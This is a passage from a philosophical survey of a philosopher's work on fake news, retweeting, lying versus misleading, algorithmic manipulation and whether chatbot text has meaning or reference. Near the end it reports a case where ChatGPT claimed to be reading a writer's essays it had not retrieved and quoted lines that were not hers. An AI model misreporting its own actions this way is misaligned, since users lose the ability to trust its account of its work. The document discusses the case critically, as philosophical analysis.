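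Joshua Habgood-Coote argued in *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019) that academics and journalists should stop using the term "fake news". He held that it has no stable public meaning, that existing words can already say what it is used to say, and that using it lends legitimacy to propagandists, who apply it to reporting they dislike. Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken replied in *Why We Should Keep Talking about Fake News* that the reasons offered so far do not justify abandoning the term. Conceptual engineers study disputes like this one, over whether to repair a concept or give it up.

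Their definition gives them a good answer to the charge that the term is redundant. "Lie", "hoax" and "propaganda" all suggest that someone set out to deceive or manipulate, so none of them covers the advertising case. The definition helps less with the term's instability, because a definition in a philosophy journal fixes the meaning only for people who adopt it. It does nothing about the term's use as propaganda, since a politician can call an accurate report "fake news" regardless of how the newspaper produced it. These limits don't defeat their conclusion, which is only that people are justified in using the term until someone gives a better reason to stop. That is much weaker than showing that the term does more good than harm.

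### Passing it on

If fake news depends on how people share stories, it matters what kind of act sharing is. In *Online Communication* (2021), a short piece for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, the three discuss amplification, which roughly means giving someone else's speech more reach. They class it as a speech act, something people do with words, like promising or warning. The clearest example is retweeting, which means passing on another person's message to one's own followers on Twitter (now X). They wrote a separate handbook chapter about this example, *On Retweeting*.

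A retweet fits badly into the older categories. Suppose a woman retweets "The bridge is closed" when the bridge is open. She has added no words, so it is odd to say that she asserted something false, and many users state in their profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement. Yet she has done more than mention that somebody wrote the sentence, because her followers may now take a longer route. Calling her act amplification describes what she did without deciding whether she vouched for the message or how much blame she deserves. Responsibility for online speech was one of the practical issues that the Oslo project was meant to clarify.

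It is unclear whether amplification is a speech act, because people can amplify by accident, which they can't do with promises. A man who writes a furious reply to a racist post may bring it to hundreds of readers who would never have seen it. His amplifying looks more like an effect of speaking, as waking the neighbours is an effect of shouting. Counting it as a speech act seems to require a kind of speech act that needs no communicative intention, or at least no intention to amplify. Such an act would support the suspicion behind the Swedish project and blur the line between what people do in speaking and what merely follows from it.

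The furious reply also shows why amplification is awkward for the policy of "fighting speech with more speech", which means answering bad speech instead of suppressing it. Answering a post online can spread it. The trio raise this as a set of puzzles for the policy, which does have some defence. People who have already seen the post may need to hear an answer, and a careful critic can describe the claim without linking to it. But she can't refute the claim without telling her audience what it is, so any rebuttal amplifies it to some extent.

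### Lying and misleading

Working alone, Pepp wrote about lying, and much of this work concerns the difference between lying and merely misleading. In an old story, men hunting for Saint Athanasius meet him on a river without recognising him and ask whether Athanasius is near. His answer, "He is not far from here," is true, but it deceives them and they hurry on.

Many people feel that misleading someone by implying something untrue is morally better than lying. In *Assertion, Lying, and Untruthfully Implicating* (2018), Pepp calls this feeling the "Difference Intuition" and explores whether anything justifies it. She defines lying in terms of asserting, and implicating as one way of meaning something without asserting it. She is rightly careful about which cases she compares, because an untruthful hint about a murder is plainly worse than a lie about liking someone's hat.

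By 2019 she was trying another approach. In *The Aesthetic Significance of the Lying-Misleading Distinction*, she notes that moral explanations face several challenges and proposes that the difference may matter aesthetically. One can admire the neatness of Athanasius's answer without thinking him more honest than a liar. It is harder to see how aesthetics could explain every use of the distinction. Under American law, for example, a misleading answer that is literally true is not perjury, and the reason is presumably not aesthetic.

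Pepp also questioned traditional analyses of lying, which break it into two parts, saying something and believing that it is false. In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum* (2018), she argues that unconscious and divided beliefs cause difficulties for these analyses, as do classic puzzles about belief that go back to Frege.

Her theory of reference makes Frege's puzzles especially pressing. Suppose a sailor calls the evening star "Hesperus" and the morning star "Phosphorus", without realising that both are Venus. He believes that Hesperus is visible tonight and that Phosphorus is not, and he sincerely tells a shipmate that Hesperus is visible. If a name contributes only its bearer to what someone says, as in the semantics that Pepp outlined with Almog and Nichols, he has said that Venus is visible. But he also believes this to be false, under the name "Phosphorus". The traditional analysis then counts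 him as saying what he thinks is false, even though he is being honest.

Lies differ in how far they depart from what the speaker believes. A host who thinks that forty people came to his party may claim that fifty came, or four hundred. In *The Size of a Lie*, forthcoming in *Inquiry*, Pepp treats this difference as a matter of degree in sincerity. She models her measure, "truthful-likeness", on work on truthlikeness, the closeness of a false theory to the truth. Her measure compares what a speaker says with what the speaker thinks, so a host who has miscounted his guests can be fully sincere even if his answer is far from the true number.

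Her most direct contribution to the debate about lying is *What Is the Commitment in Lying* (2022), in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It criticizes Emanuel Viebahn's account, which separates lying from misleading by what speakers commit themselves to, rather than by what they say, as traditional accounts do. Suppose a car has had five owners, and the dealer asks a buyer, "Did you know this one has had only one owner?" Strictly, he has asked a question and asserted nothing about the owners, but a buyer who later learns the truth will complain that he lied. Viebahn can agree, because the dealer committed himself to there having been one owner.

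Pepp accepts that this type of account is well motivated, but she objects that Viebahn does not adequately explain the commitment. He defines it as a responsibility to justify one's knowledge of what one has communicated. If the buyer asks how the dealer knows about the owners, the dealer has to answer. But Athanasius does not have to prove to his pursuers that Athanasius is somewhere else, because he can point out that he never claimed it.

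The account looks vulnerable at that last step. Athanasius escapes the demand because of what he did and didn't say, so the traditional notion of saying may explain his case after all. Viebahn could answer that the dealer cannot escape in the same way, even though he only asked a question, and that something other than saying must therefore explain the difference. He would then have to identify it without relying on the idea that the dealer is committed and Athanasius is not.

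Speakers who refuse in advance to justify their claims pose another difficulty. Suppose a man says, "Don't ask me how I know, but the mayor is resigning." If he has made it up, he has lied. Viebahn might compare him to a borrower who announces that he won't repay a loan but still owes the money. The comparison works if the man is dodging a fair question. It is less convincing if his listeners accept his terms, because they have then released him from the duty to explain, and he still seems to be lying.

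## Writing on AI: manipulative machines and the meaning of chatbot text, 2022 to 2026

Many people complain that social media feeds manipulate them. People who lie or mislead know what they are doing, but the software behind a feed presumably knows nothing. In their chapter *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken, Michaelson and the philosopher Matthew McKeever ask what such complaints could mean. The chapter covers systems ranging from Facebook's advertising algorithm to a future superintelligent AI.

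### Manipulation without intentions

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post about the chapter, explains why the complaints are puzzling. Most philosophers who work on manipulation think that manipulators must intend, perhaps unconsciously, to get someone to do something, and must show too little concern for that person as an agent. Algorithms don't seem to intend anything, and it may not help to say that the real manipulators are the engineers or their employers. In the post's example, an engineer at Instagram trains an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but keep watching. The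 second group seem to be victims of manipulation, yet the engineer only wanted to show people things they already liked.

Pepp and colleagues consider three responses. The conservative response slightly changes existing theories that define manipulation by how it influences people. The dismissive response is that it doesn't much matter whether machines literally manipulate anyone, as long as talking this way helps people make sense of their dealings with machines. A chess player, for example, can say that the computer wants her queen without having any theory of what computers want. The ameliorative response changes the concept of manipulation so that it copes better with machines. The four tentatively favour this response, which is a form of conceptual engineering.

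Their definition of manipulation has two conditions. A manipulative feature or behaviour tends to influence people's beliefs, emotions or desires in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making, and that tendency helps to explain why the feature or behaviour is there. The Instagram algorithm meets both conditions, since it shows the videos partly because they keep people watching. The second condition rules out cases like Cardiff University's example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months. He sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's appearance bypasses his reasoning but isn't manipulative, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

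This handles both cases, though it may still let in too much. A baby's cry gets adults out of bed without much reasoning on their part, and babies presumably cry as they do partly because it has that effect, but few people would call this manipulation. The four could accept the odd result if they want a useful concept rather than one that matches how people use the word. By itself, their definition looks more like the conservative response, since it adds one condition to an existing theory. It is ameliorative because they adopt it to help settle whom to hold responsible for the harm that algorithms do.

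On their account, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and the engineers' intentions matter less than whether the company took enough care before releasing it. Similarly, a dog owner can be responsible for a bite she neither wanted nor expected. A future system that made its own plans might meet the older definition, so the new one matters most for software that makes no plans.

### The Umeå lecture

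Pepp (2024) took up a parallel question about meaning in *Is LLM Meaning an illusion?*, a lecture at Umeå University on 10 May. A large language model's (LLM's) answer to a question looks meaningful, but can it be if nothing behind it intended to say anything? A recording of the lecture is online.

Pepp begins with a charge from the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues that LLMs cannot produce meaningful text, because they believe nothing, understand nothing and don't intend to communicate anything, and that users project meaning into what they read. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) quotes their warning about a "tendency of human interlocutors to impute meaning where there is none". Bender and Alexander Koller had compared an LLM to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. They argued that even if the octopus could imitate people's use of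 "coconut" perfectly, it wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to the world.

Pepp examines the charge using a distinction that Kaplan drew in 1989. According to subjectivist semantics, the view that Bianchi opposes, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. According to consumerist semantics, they get it from the language used, whatever the user believes or intends. For example, a tourist in Budapest might memorise a Hungarian sentence that she thinks is a greeting but is actually a complaint about the soup. When she says it, her words express a complaint on the consumerist view and a greeting on the subjectivist view.

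Pepp argues that people who call the meaning of LLM text an illusion rely on subjectivist semantics alone. In her view, linguistic meaning is both subjectivist and consumerist, but the meaning of LLM text is only consumerist. It therefore differs from the meaning of human text in an important way, but is not an illusion.

Pepp's conclusion follows only if "both" means that a language can supply some meaning by itself, to which a speaker's thoughts may add more. If words need a speaker's intentions as well as a language to mean anything, then LLM text lacks the intentions and Bender is right. The tourist's sentence suggests that a language can supply some meaning alone. Accepting this is still a considerable step for a defender of Cognitive Priority, even one who had already allowed that a recording can refer when someone plays it absent-mindedly.

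Her diagnosis also fits only part of the charge, because the octopus not only lacks intentions but has never come across a coconut. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, of which communicative intent is the main example but not the only one. Consumerist semantics has an answer to the lack of contact with coconuts too, since people who never met Feynman can still refer to him by name. Even if the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, the word may still mean something in its messages.

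The phrase "the language used" raises a harder problem, which is what makes it true that an LLM is using English. Koch points out that if a random letter generator happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", it would not have produced a sentence of English. LLM text looks like English because the model was trained on English, not by accident, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for the model to be using English.

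### The article in *Inquiry*

Pepp returned to the subject in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), a nineteen-page article in the journal *Inquiry*. The article's public record, which dates from January 2025, has only the start of the text and no abstract. In that opening, Pepp recalls Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms of description theories, but neither the opening nor the title is enough to show how she argues.

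In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) cite Pepp, along with Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, for the suggestion that LLM text has a derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy does. They reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful only because Carson meant something by her words and the copier preserved them. If an ant accidentally left a trail in the shape of a sentence, they argue, a photograph of it would mean no more than the trail itself.

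Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention Pepp only once and direct their detailed objections at Lederman and Mahowald. They presented an earlier version of their paper at a seminar in Pepp's department, but they thank the participants without naming them.

Their paper is a chapter of Cappelen and Sterken's *Communicating with AI* (2026), an Oxford University Press collection. Pepp took part in the 2022 workshop of the same name but did not contribute to the collection. Of the papers PhilArchive listed for her in January 2025, only the *Inquiry* article and the chapter on manipulation are about AI.

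### Two towns called Paris

A name with two bearers is a good test of Pepp's position, because both uses of the name are part of the language. Rhee mentions Paris, France, and Paris, Texas. If a woman driving north-east from Dallas asked a chatbot where to stop for lunch, and it answered "Paris has several good restaurants near the town square," almost anyone would take the answer to be about the town in Texas. But does the word "Paris" refer to that town?

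Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say it doesn't refer to anything. They hold that only a speaker's intentions can settle what an ambiguous word means on a given occasion. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the context favoured the other meaning.

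They don't require Sita to think about her intentions. She has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and the one that leads her to speak determines which kind she is talking about. An LLM has nothing equivalent, they argue, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, for both meanings. They make a similar point about the name "Muhammad" in reply to Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that a name used by an AI system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it. On that view, if a famous boxer is the dominant source, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

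The claim about vectors is true only of the first step in an LLM's processing. A typical LLM starts with a fixed vector for each piece of text, but every later layer adjusts that vector based on the surrounding words. "Paris" therefore gets different vectors after "Dallas" and after "the Louvre". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a vector is still not a concept of a town in Texas. Their case would then rest on the general claim that an LLM's vectors are not about anything, and the ambiguity of "bat" would add little support.

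They do argue for the general claim, on the grounds that any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes must determine which language is in use. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, an LLM trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They take this to show that LLMs are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible, contrary to what Lederman and Mahowald had suggested. A consumerist can accept this example, because if words get their meaning from the community's language, the same output would have different meanings in the two communities.

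Koch reaches the opposite conclusion about names in general, arguing that an LLM inherits their reference from its training data through a form of training that preserves it. He assumes that LLMs have no mental states like those of humans, but denies that they need any particular intentions for their words to refer. Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a name's existing reference in order to exclude people who, for example, hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. But training pushes an LLM to use names as people used them in the training texts, and this may serve the same purpose as the intention.

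With "Paris", however, the training texts contain two chains of communication, one going back to each town. Inheriting from both would explain why the chatbot's word could refer to either town, but not why it refers to one. Rhee similarly argues that a chain of use doesn't explain how the context selects among the many things associated with a name. Koch could reply that texts about Texas did more than texts about France to produce this answer. That may be true, but it would be hard to establish, since texts about the French capital have probably contributed a good deal to any sentence the chatbot writes about restaurants in Paris.

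Another reply to Koch, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that chains of communication reach an LLM's output and derives the reference of its names from its designers' intentions. The designers know nothing about this woman's lunch. At most, they have a general intention that answers be about whatever the question makes relevant. Given that intention, the name would refer to the town in Texas, but mostly because of the context.

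Pepp's own position has a problem at the same point. English contains a separate name "Paris" for each town. When a person says "Paris", the subjectivist side of meaning can determine which name is meant, because the speaker is thinking of one of the towns. LLM text has no subjectivist side, so Pepp needs an answer to her own objection to Wettstein, that a shared name would refer to all of its bearers or to none.

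The case would be easier if the woman had asked whether there was anywhere to eat in Paris, because the chatbot's "Paris" could then take its reference from hers. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave room for outputs that depend on a user's prompt in this way. But in the original case, the name first appears in the chatbot's answer. Pepp could say that a language supplies conventions for conversation as well as a vocabulary. One such convention might be that a reply is about whatever would make it an answer to the question.

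Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend a view close to this, though they don't cite Pepp. They hold that chatbots output meaningful sentences because engineers built them to reproduce patterns that come from a linguistic community's history. This requires no intentions, and they don't mean it as praise. In their main example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It answered, "I am actually reading them," though it had not retrieved the essays. Readers naturally take "them" to refer to her essays, and the sentence can be false only if it is meaningful.

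Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". The pretence is often useful, because the interpretation that best fits the question is usually informative. On this view, Guinzburg caught ChatGPT in a falsehood only within the pretence. The view is consistent, but she doesn't seem to have been pretending when she objected that the lines ChatGPT quoted were not hers.

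Conventions of conversation won't settle every case. Suppose the chatbot had recommended restaurants near the town square in Paris and added that the Louvre was worth a visit. A person who said this could usually explain which Paris she meant, or admit that she had mixed up the two. If the chatbot had neither in mind, asking it would only produce more text. Pepp should probably agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that nothing determines the reference of "Paris" in this answer. But something may still determine it in the ordinary answer, the one without the Louvre. The story of Sita shows, at most, that a speaker's intention can override the context. Without an intention, nothing overrides the context of the woman's question, which clearly favours Texas.
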